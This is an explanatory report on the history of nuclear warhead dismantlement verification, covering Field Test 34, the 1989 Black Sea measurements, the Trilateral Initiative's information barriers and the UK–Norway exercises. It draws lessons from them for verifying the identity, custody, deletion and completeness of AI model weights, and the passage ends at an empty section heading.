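# Nuclear warhead dismantlement verification as a precedent for verifying custody and deletion of AI model weights

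## What must an inspector confirm, and what must the inspector not learn?

Nuclear warhead dismantlement verification means confirming that a state has taken apart the warheads it promised to take apart. The state that owns the warheads, called the host, declares what it has and what it will do with it. The inspector, who may come from another state or an international agency, checks the declaration. Treaties between the United States and Russia have largely avoided verifying warheads directly. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that inspectors verified missile silos, submarines and bombers, and counted warheads only indirectly, through them. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would bring inspectors close to some of the most heavily guarded objects a state owns.

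In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a way to verify nuclear disarmament without exposing weapon designs. The United Kingdom and Norway began working together on the same problem in 2007. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence could similarly have to show that they hold a particular model, have kept it in place or have erased it, without handing it over.

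### What a warhead gives away

Most modern warheads work in two stages. Conventional explosives first compress a core of fissile material, the pit, until a nuclear chain reaction runs through it. The energy from that explosion then starts fusion in a second component, the secondary. The pit contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both. Weapon-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with about 6 percent plutonium-240, a slightly heavier isotope that builds up while the material is in a reactor.

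An inspector can recognise these materials through a closed container because they are radioactive. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector with fine energy resolution can tell plutonium-239 from uranium-235 by the peaks in the spectrum. Neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split on their own. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated that a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons per second, some 55,000 of them from plutonium-240, while a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium emits fewer than two. They found that a warhead with a uranium core inside a tungsten shell would be almost undetectable by its own radiation.

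The same radiation carries information about the warhead's design. Low-energy gamma rays barely penetrate heavy metal, so their strength relative to high-energy ones indicates what lies between the fissile material and the detector. The neutron count depends on the shape of the core as well as its mass. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) describes a more direct method, in which a gamma detector with a narrow field of view would be moved step by step along a warhead to measure the size and position of the parts inside. Better data makes the inspector harder to fool, but it also reveals more about the design.

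### Two reasons for secrecy

A host guards its designs for both national security and legal reasons. A rival who learned them could copy techniques or judge how advanced the weapons are. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to "assist, encourage, or induce" a state without them to make them. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to receive them, make them or seek help in making them.

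How much this rules out is open to interpretation. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British research, reports that the United Kingdom takes the strict view that verification must reveal no design or manufacturing information to the inspector. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008) note that the treaty leaves open questions such as whether an unintentional leak counts as assistance and whether revealing information about non-nuclear components would breach it. Using inspectors from another nuclear-weapon state would ease the legal difficulty, but the security concern would remain. On the strict reading, a host cannot waive secrecy as a gesture of good faith, because the duty also protects states that are not taking part in the inspection.

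### From deployment to disposition

*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo published in 2010 by the London research organisation VERTIC, describes what happens to a retired American warhead. The military separates it from its missile or aircraft and stores it until the Department of Energy takes it to the Pantex plant in Texas. Within 72 hours of arrival, plant staff check it with gamma or neutron detectors. In a disassembly bay, workers remove the casing, the firing components and other non-nuclear parts. The remaining physics package, which holds the explosives and the nuclear components, goes to a separate cell, where workers take out the high explosive, the pit and the secondary. After that, the warhead no longer exists for accounting purposes. The whole job takes five days to three weeks.

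After disassembly, Pantex burns the explosives, stores the pits in steel containers and sends the secondaries to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The last step, disposition, converts the fissile material to a form such as reactor fuel. The British Ministry of Defence treats disposition as separate from dismantlement, which matters to an inspector because a pit in storage could go back into a weapon. Less public information is available on Russian practice, but the sequence appears to be broadly similar. In both the United States and Russia, an inspector who is not allowed to watch the disassembly sees one closed container go in and several come out, and needs other evidence that the parts coming out are from the warhead that went in.

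### Field Test 34: the price of access

The United States first measured this conflict on its own weapons. From June to October 1967 the Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran Field Test 34 at four nuclear plants. Washington had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000, and both would have had to destroy weapons to supply it. American officers stood in for foreign inspectors. They examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes and had to say which were which, while classification specialists counted the secrets that came into view. The organisers varied access over four levels, and Cliff and colleagues reproduce the results:

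| Access level | What inspectors could do with the weapons | Secrets exposed during weapon inspection | Secrets exposed in the whole test | Correct calls, real or fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | View, weigh and measure the exterior | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| 2 | Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 4 | 41 | 68% |
| 3 | Also take photographs and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 6 | 60 | 75% |
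| 4 | Also examine X-ray plates | 58 | 112 | 80% |

According to the test's final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), inspectors' calls were right 49 percent of the time at the lowest level of access and 81 percent at the highest. At the lowest level they did no better than guessing, since calling every item real would have scored 56 percent. Adding a look through the access doors and a Geiger counter raised the score by 20 points and exposed only two more secrets during weapon inspection. Adding X-ray plates raised it by another five points and exposed 52 more. That gain is weak evidence that the plates helped, since two-man teams improved with them (from 61 to 83 percent) but four-man teams did worse (from 89 to 78). Even at the highest level, about one call in five was wrong, and the report concluded that inspectors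 would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

The inspectors also analysed the recovered plutonium and uranium in laboratories run by the host, where they did much worse. Laboratory staff cheated in 187 sample operations, in some cases by remotely changing a mass spectrometer's readout. Inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because equipment failed or a staff member made a mistake. Three professional scientists from the Y-12 plant repeated part of the exercise and caught none. The report recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory, but this would also create a risk for the host. One team picked up a minute radioactive sample in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and its analysis revealed classified information.

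### The Black Sea experiments: a spectrum without a filter

On 5 July 1989, a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American non-governmental organisation, boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta and measured a warhead with a germanium gamma detector. The Soviet government wanted to show that inspectors could verify limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea. The US government opposed such limits, and the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its ships. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders so close to one of its warheads with such an instrument.

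*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) describes measurements from a detector placed on the missile's launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The detector recorded clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also picked up traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, and from these the team inferred that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel. A measurement meant to detect a warhead had thus revealed something about how the host made its material.

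Whether the spectrum revealed the warhead's design is disputed. Fetter and colleagues fitted simplified warhead models to it and found that many combinations worked, with anything from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium. They concluded that such a measurement cannot uncover sensitive details, although they could not get a good fit with a uranium shell directly around the plutonium, which counts against one type of design. Cochran, who led the team, reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that Russian weapon laboratories later rejected their conclusion. Meanwhile, scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had started from a library of US designs and searched for the parameters that best matched the spectrum. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon of a particular kind, and thought the finding harmless to Soviet security. Even so, a host cannot judge a release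 of data by what a newcomer could work out from it, because the inspector's government may have its own designs for comparison.

The Soviet hosts also lost some control of the visit. They allowed ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. By Cochran's account, he and Fetter added set-up and calibration periods and collected about 24 minutes of data.

Soviet scientists tried to detect the warhead from farther away, most successfully with neutron detectors on helicopters. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) reports that at about 30 metres, the section of the ship with the missile gave 6.9 counts per second above background, against a detection threshold of 2.5. At about 76 metres, the reading was 2.9, barely above the threshold of 2.7. The system could locate a neutron source on the ship but could not identify the type of warhead.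 The gamma spectrum also did not establish whether the object was a working warhead. The Soviet hosts had told the Americans which tube to measure, and Anderson and colleagues mention suggestions that the fissile material was not a warhead.

Nobody filtered the data in 1989, but Fetter and colleagues proposed a detector that would record only a few narrow energy bands. Later projects built information barriers, which are equipment and procedures that take a secret measurement and release only an agreed, non-secret result, usually pass or fail. A barrier can test an attribute, a property checked against an agreed public threshold, such as a plutonium mass above two kilograms. It can instead compare the item with a template, a stored measurement of a reference item. The template stays secret, but the comparison is only as good as the inspector's grounds for believing that the reference item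 was genuine.

### Model weights

A trained AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The developer stores them as files, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power and skilled work, but copying the files takes little of either. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove the developer's restrictions with further training. Developers therefore guard weights as a commercial asset, and states have reason to keep the most capable models from rivals and criminals.

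Arms controllers did not have computer files in mind, so the comparison with warheads is an inference, and an imperfect one. Someone who learns a warhead's design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone who reads a weight file in full has the model. Weights also have no counterpart to Article I, so a developer is generally freer than a nuclear-weapon state to decide how much an inspector may see, subject to export controls and contracts. Files can also be compared exactly, which is impossible with radiation measurements.

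The usual tool for that comparison is a commitment, a short value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. It is usually a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string computed from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes commitments for arms control itself, so that states can track warheads and prove that they respect treaty limits while keeping sensitive data hidden. A commitment prevents the host from changing its record undetected, but it doesn't show that the record was true, because the host can commit to a false entry.

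### Four claims

Persbo and Bjørningstad list the questions that an inspector would face even over a single warhead. Is the object a warhead or a dummy? Do the parts that emerge come from that object or from a hidden stock? If the goal is complete disarmament, has the state declared everything, and is it secretly making more? Questions of this kind come down to four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

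- Identity: this is the declared item. For weights, the file is the model that the developer says it is.
- Custody: it stayed where it was. Nobody swapped, opened or moved the container, or copied the file.
- Destruction: the host has destroyed it. The warhead is in pieces, or the storage device no longer holds the weights.
- Completeness: no other exists. The host has no undeclared warheads, or no further copies of the file.

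Evidence that an object was dismantled can be worthless without evidence that it was a real warhead, because a host could dismantle a dummy in full view of the inspector and keep the warhead. Custody can help confirm that the object is real, because one that inspectors have followed from a missile base is more credible than one that first appears at the factory gate. A 1997 US Department of Energy study, summarised by Cliff and colleagues, found that it was very difficult to determine whether an item presented for dismantlement was a genuine warhead, and suggested that the chain of custody might have to begin at the deployment site.

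Completeness is the hardest of the four to support because it concerns things the inspector has never seen. It also matters more for models than for warheads. Dismantling a real warhead leaves the host with one fewer, even if it has hidden others, whereas a developer that erases one copy of the weights and keeps another still has the model.

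## What did the Trilateral Initiative build, and why did it never enter into force?

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia retired thousands of warheads and declared tens of tonnes of their plutonium to be surplus. In 1993 the United States placed two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium under IAEA monitoring. Shea, who ran the IAEA office for the later initiative throughout its existence, points out in *The Trilateral Initiative* that all of this material was already in unclassified forms and that the United States could have withdrawn it at will.

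*Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, traces the Initiative to 1996, when senior Russian officials told Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, that they might be interested in joint work on disarmament. Blix proposed a three-way exercise. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years* (Nicholas, 2023) dates the launch to 17 September 1996, when Blix met the Russian atomic energy minister and the American energy secretary in Vienna. The holders of these three offices then met at least once a year, and a Joint Working Group of experts did most of the work. The group was to design a system through which either state could permanently submit weapon plutonium or uranium to the IAEA while the material was still in classified form.

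### Four levels of verification

The parties first had to decide how much the IAEA should try to confirm. They considered four levels:

| Level | What the IAEA would verify | How the parties judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fissile material that the host has already converted to unclassified forms | Needs no new framework, but conversion is slow and costly |
| 2 | Material in classified forms, without establishing whether it is a warhead or part of one | Difficult but achievable |
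| 3 | That an item is a warhead or a particular component, down to the model | Far greater security concerns, and inspectors would need templates they could trust |
| 4 | The whole sequence, starting when the host takes warheads off missiles and aircraft | An extension of level 3, with the same problems |

They chose level 2, largely to save time. A pit's shape, mass and composition are secret, so the host has to melt and chemically process it before ordinary inspection can begin. In *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko, 2017), Shea estimates that admitting pits before this processing could speed up disarmament by more than ten years. Shea's chapter also lists nine things an inspector might check about a secret item. The Initiative would have covered only the first three: whether the item contains plutonium or highly enriched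 uranium, whether the isotopes are typical of weapons, and whether the mass exceeds a minimum. The other six include the item's dimensions, its exact mass and the model of warhead it belongs to.

Under Level 2, an inspector would therefore not learn whether a container held a pit from a dismantled warhead or plutonium that had never been in a warhead. The system could still be useful, because plutonium that a host permanently surrenders cannot go into a new weapon, wherever it came from.

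### Why the IAEA could not measure as usual

IAEA safeguards use inspections and accounting to check that civil nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They rely on exact figures for the material's quantity and composition. The Joint Working Group reviewed inspectors' existing methods and, as Cliff and colleagues report, concluded that every one could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. It also looked for an instrument that inspectors could use freely because it could not detect secrets, but found none.

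The group therefore kept the sensitive instruments, put them behind an information barrier and settled on three attributes to test:

- The item contains plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less.
- The mass of plutonium is above a minimum that the parties agree for each facility.

The ratio distinguishes weapon-grade plutonium from most of the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, which has more of the heavier isotope. According to Shea, all the plutonium in Russian and American weapons meets this ratio. The group did no comparable work on uranium, although the Initiative was meant to cover uranium too.

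### From radiation to a verdict

Two instruments supply the data. The first is a high-resolution gamma spectrometer, which detects plutonium by the peaks in its gamma spectrum. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues) describes measuring the isotope ratio by comparing the two isotopes' emissions in a narrow band near 640 kiloelectronvolts. Because gamma rays in this band have nearly equal energies, the container wall weakens both signals by nearly the same proportion and barely changes their ratio.

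Gamma-ray measurements cannot determine the mass of the plutonium, because a thick piece absorbs most of the gamma rays emitted deep inside it. Neutrons, which come mainly from the spontaneous fission of plutonium-240, escape much more easily, but a simple count of them is not a reliable measure of mass. Some come from other reactions, such as alpha particles from the plutonium striking oxygen, and some fission neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons.

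A neutron multiplicity counter separates these effects by timing. A fission usually releases several neutrons at once, whereas the alpha reactions release them singly. The counter records how often neutrons arrive alone, in pairs and in threes. From these three rates a computer can solve for three unknowns: the rate of spontaneous fission, the share of neutrons from alpha reactions and the amount of multiplication inside the item. The fission rate gives the mass of plutonium-240, after a correction for two rarer isotopes that also split spontaneously. If *m* is that mass and *r* is the ratio from the gamma spectrum, the mass of plutonium-239 is *m*/*r*, and the total is approximately

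*M* = *m* × (1 + 1/*r*).

Suppose the spectrum of a sealed container gives a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.065, and the neutron data give 0.18 kilograms of plutonium-240 (both numbers are invented). The container holds 0.18 / 0.065 = 2.77 kilograms of plutonium-239, and about 2.95 kilograms of plutonium in all. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, the item passes all three tests. Both the ratio and the mass may be secret, so the computer must do this arithmetic behind the barrier and then discard the figures.

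The inspector now knows that the container holds at least 2 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio no higher than 0.1. A container with 2.1 kilograms at a ratio of 0.09 would give the same result as one with 5 kilograms at 0.05. The tests do not show whether the plutonium is a pit, a plain ingot or several loose pieces, or whether it was ever in a warhead.

The inspector also would not know whether the host had kept some of the plutonium. Podvig estimates that most modern weapons probably contain 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium. If a host recast 100 four-kilogram pits and submitted just over 2 kilograms from each, every container would pass, and the host would have almost 200 kilograms left, enough for nearly 50 more pits. A higher threshold would reduce the amount the host could keep but also reveal more about the design, because inspectors would know that each pit contained at least that much.

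### The device

Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), a team from the United States, Russia and the IAEA, described the design in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. Shielded enclosures around the detectors and computers stop electromagnetic signals from carrying data out or interfering from outside. The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are stored in read-only memory, and the measurements are stored in volatile memory, which is erased when the power goes off. The operator has a few switches, the inspector has a yes-or-no display, and each connection through the information barrier carries data in only one direction.

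A separate unit called the security watchdog controls the equipment's power. If someone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power and the data are lost. The power stays off until the operators take the system out of its secure mode and a set time has passed.

The device also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see the raw data from an unclassified test item. The security circuits are linked to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment should work the same way in both modes. An inspector who has seen the device measure a known sample correctly therefore has some reason to trust its result for a classified one. This holds only if the host has not altered the device, and the parties had not settled how an inspector could confirm that.

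Two American prototypes also gave some reason for caution. The US team demonstrated one at Los Alamos in June 1999, and a second, built outside the Initiative, measured six attributes the following summer. According to Langner and colleagues, both had intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode hid the diagnostic information. The team suggested giving the host private access to error codes through a one-way link, so that the host could not use it to tamper with the system.

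### The 2009 demonstration

Russia had not built its own version when the Initiative ended in 2002. American and Russian weapon laboratories continued the work under contract, without the IAEA, and the VNIIEF institute at Sarov completed the device in 2009. Its name, AVNG, refers to attribute verification with neutron and gamma measurements. The detectors and computers were in a shielded room, and three pairs of red and green lamps on a panel outside showed the results. The neutron counter had 164 helium-filled tubes around a space large enough for a standard storage container. A control computer enforced a fixed order of work, so nobody could measure an item before calibrating the detectors and recording the background radiation.

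Unclassified test sources came in containers with two grooves cut into the side, and the device would enter open mode rather than secure mode only if optical sensors detected the grooves. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that only the control computer received the sensors' signal. A second computer, which analysed the measurements, had no information about the container type and ran the same program each time.

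VNIIEF demonstrated the device over three days in June 2009, with the minimum mass set at 2 kilograms. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* (Livke, Hauck and colleagues) gives the certified values of the four plutonium sources made for testing the device. The lamp colours below follow from comparing those values with the thresholds, and the last column comes from *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010).

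| Plutonium in the source | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Correct lamps (plutonium, ratio, mass) | Measured in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 kg | 0.072 | Green, green, red | Days 1 and 2 |
| 3.477 kg | 0.072 | Green, green, green | Day 1 |
| 0.999 kg | 0.254 | Green, red, red | Days 2 and 3 |
| 2.006 kg | 0.107 | Green, red, green | Not listed |

The operators also measured an imitator, which gave off fission neutrons and gamma rays of many energies, but not plutonium's. Kondratov and colleagues report that the lamps showed the correct result every time. On the last day the operators opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the mains supply, and each time the system shut down as intended. It also rejected an attempt at calibration with an empty container.

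The American observers followed the work only by telephone and video from a conference room in an open part of the site, watching each morning's recording in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, to look for in the recording. At one point they chose which source the operators would measure next.

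The demonstration showed that a Russian-built device could sort known plutonium sources correctly and respond to interference. But the test was limited. Almost all the measurements were in open mode. For the one secure measurement of plutonium, the operators filled in the groove on a test container so that the device would treat the contents as secret. The source closest to both thresholds does not appear among the measurements, so the results give little evidence of how the device handles borderline items.

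The four sources placed in the device were all plutonium dioxide powder, not weapon components. The Mayak plant in the Urals had made the powder from the spent fuel of power reactors. The 3.477-kilogram source turned all three lamps green, which was correct because the powder met every threshold. But the result shows that a pass is weak evidence of where the plutonium came from.

### Storage, sampling and conversion

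After the measurement, inspectors would seal the container and place it in a monitored store, where tags, seals and surveillance equipment would track its identity, condition and location. The parties had largely agreed on arrangements for two sites, the Mayak storage facility in Russia and the K-Area facility at Savannah River in the United States. Langner and colleagues also discuss fitting simple radiation probes to the storage positions to show that each item was still there without moving it. In 2001 the evidence for these probes came from computer simulations.

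The working group would have preferred automatic monitoring of every item on its way into storage, but according to Cliff and colleagues its members could agree only on checking a sample of the stored items. To set the sample size, they needed to know how large a loss would matter. Ordinary safeguards use 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount from which a state might make a first bomb. That figure means little for countries with arsenals, since Podvig's table lists about 180 tonnes of plutonium outside safeguards for Russia and about 86 for the United States. The group instead assumed that the removal of about 1 percent of the monitored inventory could signal a strategic change. Its members called this the "one per-cent solution" and used it in practice, though the parties never formally adopted it.

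Even 1 percent is a lot of plutonium. In a separate 2000 agreement, the two countries each committed to dispose of 34 tonnes. One percent of 34 tonnes is 340 kilograms, enough for 85 weapons at 4 kilograms each.

The rule makes sampling much easier. Suppose that every container holds the same amount, that the host has tampered with 1 percent of them, and that a check always exposes tampering. In a very large store, the chance that *n* randomly chosen containers are all intact is about 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 containers. About 300 checks would therefore give a 95 percent chance of finding tampering, however large the store was. A store of 500 containers would need 225 checks. If the host had tampered with only one container in a thousand, 299 checks in a large store would have only about a 26 percent chance of finding tampering. The 95 percent target is illustrative,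 and the assumption that a check always exposes tampering is generous, because an attribute check would miss a substitute that passed all three tests.

Eventually the host would convert the plutonium into reactor fuel. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from a Vienna research centre, describes how inspectors would verify the items again on arrival at the conversion plant and then treat the plant as a black box. Monitors around its perimeter would make sure that fissile material entered only in tracked containers. Conversion would remove the plutonium's secret properties, so inspectors would measure everything that came out using ordinary safeguards methods.

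Once a year, they would enter the plant under managed access to check for accumulated weapon components and hidden openings. The working group thought this would be practical only if the parties agreed on the plant's architectural plans before building it. They never discussed any specific plans.

### The draft agreement

The legal work produced a model verification agreement, which each state could use as the basis for its own treaty with the IAEA. *The Trilateral Initiative* (Rockwood, 2014) dates its negotiation to between 1999 and 2001. Each state would decide which material to submit and when, but submission would be irrevocable and inspections obligatory. Under the older voluntary arrangements, a state could withdraw material, and the IAEA inspected only on the rare occasions when it had money to spare.

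Mayhew explains in *Verification Is Possible* that monitoring could end if the material moved to another IAEA verification regime, or if the host had used it up or diluted it beyond practical recovery. The parties also discussed letting a state substitute other material of equal quantity and isotopic content.

The parties never agreed on what would make a removal irreversible. A similar dispute arose in the separate talks on plutonium disposal, where American experts thought that mixing plutonium with highly radioactive waste and turning it into glass would be enough to deter reuse. Russian experts objected that this would be too easy to undo.

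The cost was also unsettled. One unofficial estimate was $10 million a year. In 1999 the IAEA's director general set out five ways to raise the money, and the agency's Board of Governors discussed the Initiative at length that year without choosing one.

### Why it ended

Political support seemed strong at first. In 2000, a conference of all the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty called on the three partners to complete the Initiative and put it into effect. By November 2001, according to Shea, Russia and the United States were very close to accepting the model agreement, but it went no further.

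One obstacle was a disagreement over what each side would submit. The United States wanted both countries to submit roughly the same amounts and forms of plutonium, and it planned to submit whole pits. Russia intended to melt its pits down and submit two-kilogram balls. *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* describes the Americans' disappointment that this ruled out the symmetry usual in arms control between the two countries. The United States would have submitted intact weapon components, while Russia submitted metal that could have come from anywhere in its stockpile. Melting the pits down would also have removed the secrets of shape and mass that the information barrier was meant to protect, although the exact isotopic make-up would have remained sensitive.

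Russia's negotiators also lacked authority. Ambassador Mikhail Ryzhov, who represented Russia on the IAEA's board, asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement with the agency and did not get it.

Shea says that the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, which committed each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, also took political momentum away from the Initiative. A different team of American officials negotiated it, and the IAEA first heard of it when the talks were almost over. The agreement provided for possible IAEA verification but made no arrangements for material in classified forms, which the Initiative was meant to verify. Russia suspended its participation in the agreement in 2016.

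New governments then took office in both countries. The Bush administration did not support the conference's 2000 disarmament programme, which included the Initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In September 2002 the two states declared the work a success and ended it. Each remained free to negotiate with the IAEA when it wished, but neither did.

Mayhew attributes the failure mainly to bad timing, since political interest ran out just as the technical and legal work was nearing completion. Mayhew also notes that the Initiative was easy to abandon because it was set up as a feasibility study, with no target for how much material either country would submit. The quarrel over pits and balls suggests that timing was not the only problem. It concerned what each country was willing to give up, and more time might not have resolved it.

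In its final report in 2002, the working group said that it had "found no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from verifying plutonium released from defence programmes. Outsiders cannot easily test this conclusion, because the three parties kept the report and its technical annexes confidential, and much of the public history comes from Shea. The group was also judging its own work, seven years before the Russian device was ready, and its conclusion covered only level 2, which did not require anyone to show that an item was a warhead. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, went further that September, telling the IAEA's General Conference that the methods could verify "any form of fissile material". The group had claimed this only for plutonium, and said that many of its approaches might apply to other materials.

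The group had not finished working out how inspectors could be sure that nobody had tampered with their equipment. The parties also had not decided what should happen if a container failed its test, or how that would affect the status of everything else in the store.

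## What did the UK–Norway exercises show about inspecting a secret process?

The Trilateral Initiative would have begun with plutonium already in a container, leaving open whether it came from a warhead. The United Kingdom and Norway studied an earlier step, the dismantlement itself, to find out whether inspectors who could not watch the disassembly could still track the fissile material from the bomb entering the plant to the container leaving it.

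At the 2005 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United Kingdom offered to work with other governments on verification, and Norway accepted. In early 2007, experts from four Norwegian research institutions met staff from the British Ministry of Defence, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and dismantles British warheads, and VERTIC, which became the independent observer. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments' working paper for the next review conference, describes this as the first such research collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The partners ran two projects, one to build an information barrier and one to study managed access, the host's planned control of where inspectors go and what they see, carry and record.

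### Torland and Luvania

The planners invented two countries and a treaty between them. Torland, which has nuclear weapons, declares that it will dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and invites Luvania, which has none, to verify the dismantlement of one. The task ends when the bomb's pit goes into a monitored store. Hoibraten (2011) notes that the planners began with one warhead out of many because they considered this the "easiest" task. It also meant they did not have to address whether Torland had declared all its weapons.

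Norway played Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania. The swap let each side see the problem from the other's position. It also reduced the risk of breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the Norwegian hosts had no weapon secrets to reveal. The exercises used existing facilities in Norway to represent a weapons complex. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium. Cobalt-60 gives off strong gamma rays but no neutrons, so the exercises could not test how well a neutron detector would find stolen plutonium.

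### December 2008: negotiating access

*Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) describes the first visit, which followed a rehearsal in November. The British inspectors wanted to understand the process, find the weak points in the chain of custody and propose a seal or measurement for each. The hosts escorted them closely through the explosives stores, the dismantlement area and the storage areas, and kept sensitive objects under shrouds.

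Torland agreed to many requests only "in principle" and referred others to a higher authority. This was partly a negotiating tactic, but the two governments also give a security reason. Pieces of information that are harmless on their own can become sensitive once an inspector puts them together, so a host may want to see all the requests before it commits to any.

Torland, the host, refused outright when Luvania asked to use the information barrier on the bare bomb. Luvania argued that this would show the reading came from the bomb and not from some other object in a container. Torland suspected a ploy, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing.

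The visit ended with a draft agreement that lacked detail in several areas. With only six months until the next visit, the planners asked the British team what was missing and answered in the minutes of an imaginary meeting. Many of the British players never read them. In June the two teams still had to negotiate many points, including building plans, serial numbers and which surfaces seals could go on.

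### June 2009: following the pit

The second visit lasted several days. Each morning the teams met at the inspector station, a low-security area where the inspectors could use their own computers. Before going further, the inspectors showed identification, handed over phones and watches, went through a metal detector search and, notionally, changed into clothes that Torland supplied. Torland also supplied every instrument used inside, and its staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors supervised. Torland issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them.

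The inspectors tracked the pit in six steps:

1. Before the bomb arrived, they had the dismantlement area swept with handheld gamma and neutron detectors, to show that nobody had hidden radioactive material there.
2. They had possible exits sealed straight after the sweep. From then on, they checked all people, equipment and containers going in or out, except sealed containers that Torland declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
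3. They used the information barrier on the container that was said to hold the bomb.
4. After each stage of dismantlement, they used the barrier on the container that was said to hold the pit, and ordinary radiation detectors on all the others. A container with no radioactivity could leave.
5. They sealed the pit's container, which spent each night in a secured area and finally went to the monitored store.
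6. They repeated the sweep to check that nothing had stayed behind.

On its own, a green light from the barrier showed only that a container held cobalt-60, but the other steps let inspectors infer where the cobalt-60 came from. If the rooms held no radioactive material at the start, one radioactive object went in, and only one of the containers coming out was radioactive, then that container very probably held the object that went in. The inspectors could conclude this without seeing the disassembly, provided that the sweeps had missed nothing and no seal had been bypassed.

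Torland supplied the seals and could have kept duplicates, so the inspectors added glitter in a clear adhesive to each one. This gave each seal a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. The inspectors photographed the pattern when the seal went on and again later. They then compared the two images at the inspector station, using their own software to switch rapidly between them so that any difference would stand out.

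The security cameras were notional and covered places that Torland considered harmless, such as ceilings and exits that nobody was supposed to use. When the inspectors found a disturbed seal, the imaginary footage showed an employee who had not been briefed on the exercise pulling on a door. The episode illustrates why inspectors want a second source of evidence, but not how well real cameras would have worked.

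### High confidence, but in what?

The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared as the Odin weapon had moved through the dismantlement process as described. Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets.

None of this established that the object was an Odin bomb. The inspectors had a partial record of the weapon's history, and a few of them had seen its outer casing and could compare dimensions and serial numbers with Torland's documents. But a host that built a dummy could also have written the documents. The difficulty of showing that the first item presented is what the host declares is called the initialization problem, and the exercises did not set out to solve it. The barrier could not even have tested for a minimum mass of plutonium, because Torland's declaration did not mention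 mass.

The inspectors' "high confidence" in the chain of custody was their opinion of a plan that no adversary had tested. Unlike Field Test 34, the 2009 exercise did not score the inspectors against known fakes. Participants identified several moments when the host could have diverted material or caused a false measurement, but Norway and the United Kingdom report no attempt to do so. The teams also assumed that their instruments were genuine, without authenticating them. The two governments called for a way to measure such confidence.

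### Peeling seals and too few escorts

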